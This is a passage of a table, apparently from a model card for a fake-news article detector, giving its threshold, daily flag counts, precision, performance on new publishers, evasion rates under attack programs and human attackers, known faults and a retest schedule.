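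| Unsuitable use | Removing articles or deciding whether a claim is true |
| Threshold | 0.9 |
| Typical day | 2,000 articles, about 20 of them fake |
| Articles flagged | 92 a day: 13 fake and 79 real |
| Fakes missed | 7 of 20 a day |
| Precision | 14%, or 8–23% given the uncertain base rate |
| Fakes caught from new publishers | 65% on average, 52–78% depending on the publishers |
| Attack programs, 50 queries | 25% of flagged fakes escape; if every publisher attacked, about 10 of 20 fakes caught |
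| Human attackers, 50 attempts | 45% of flagged fakes escape; if every publisher attacked, about 7 of 20 fakes caught |
| Known faults | No access to evidence; ignores text after 512 tokens |
| Next test | In three months, or after any change to the detector, threshold or query limit |
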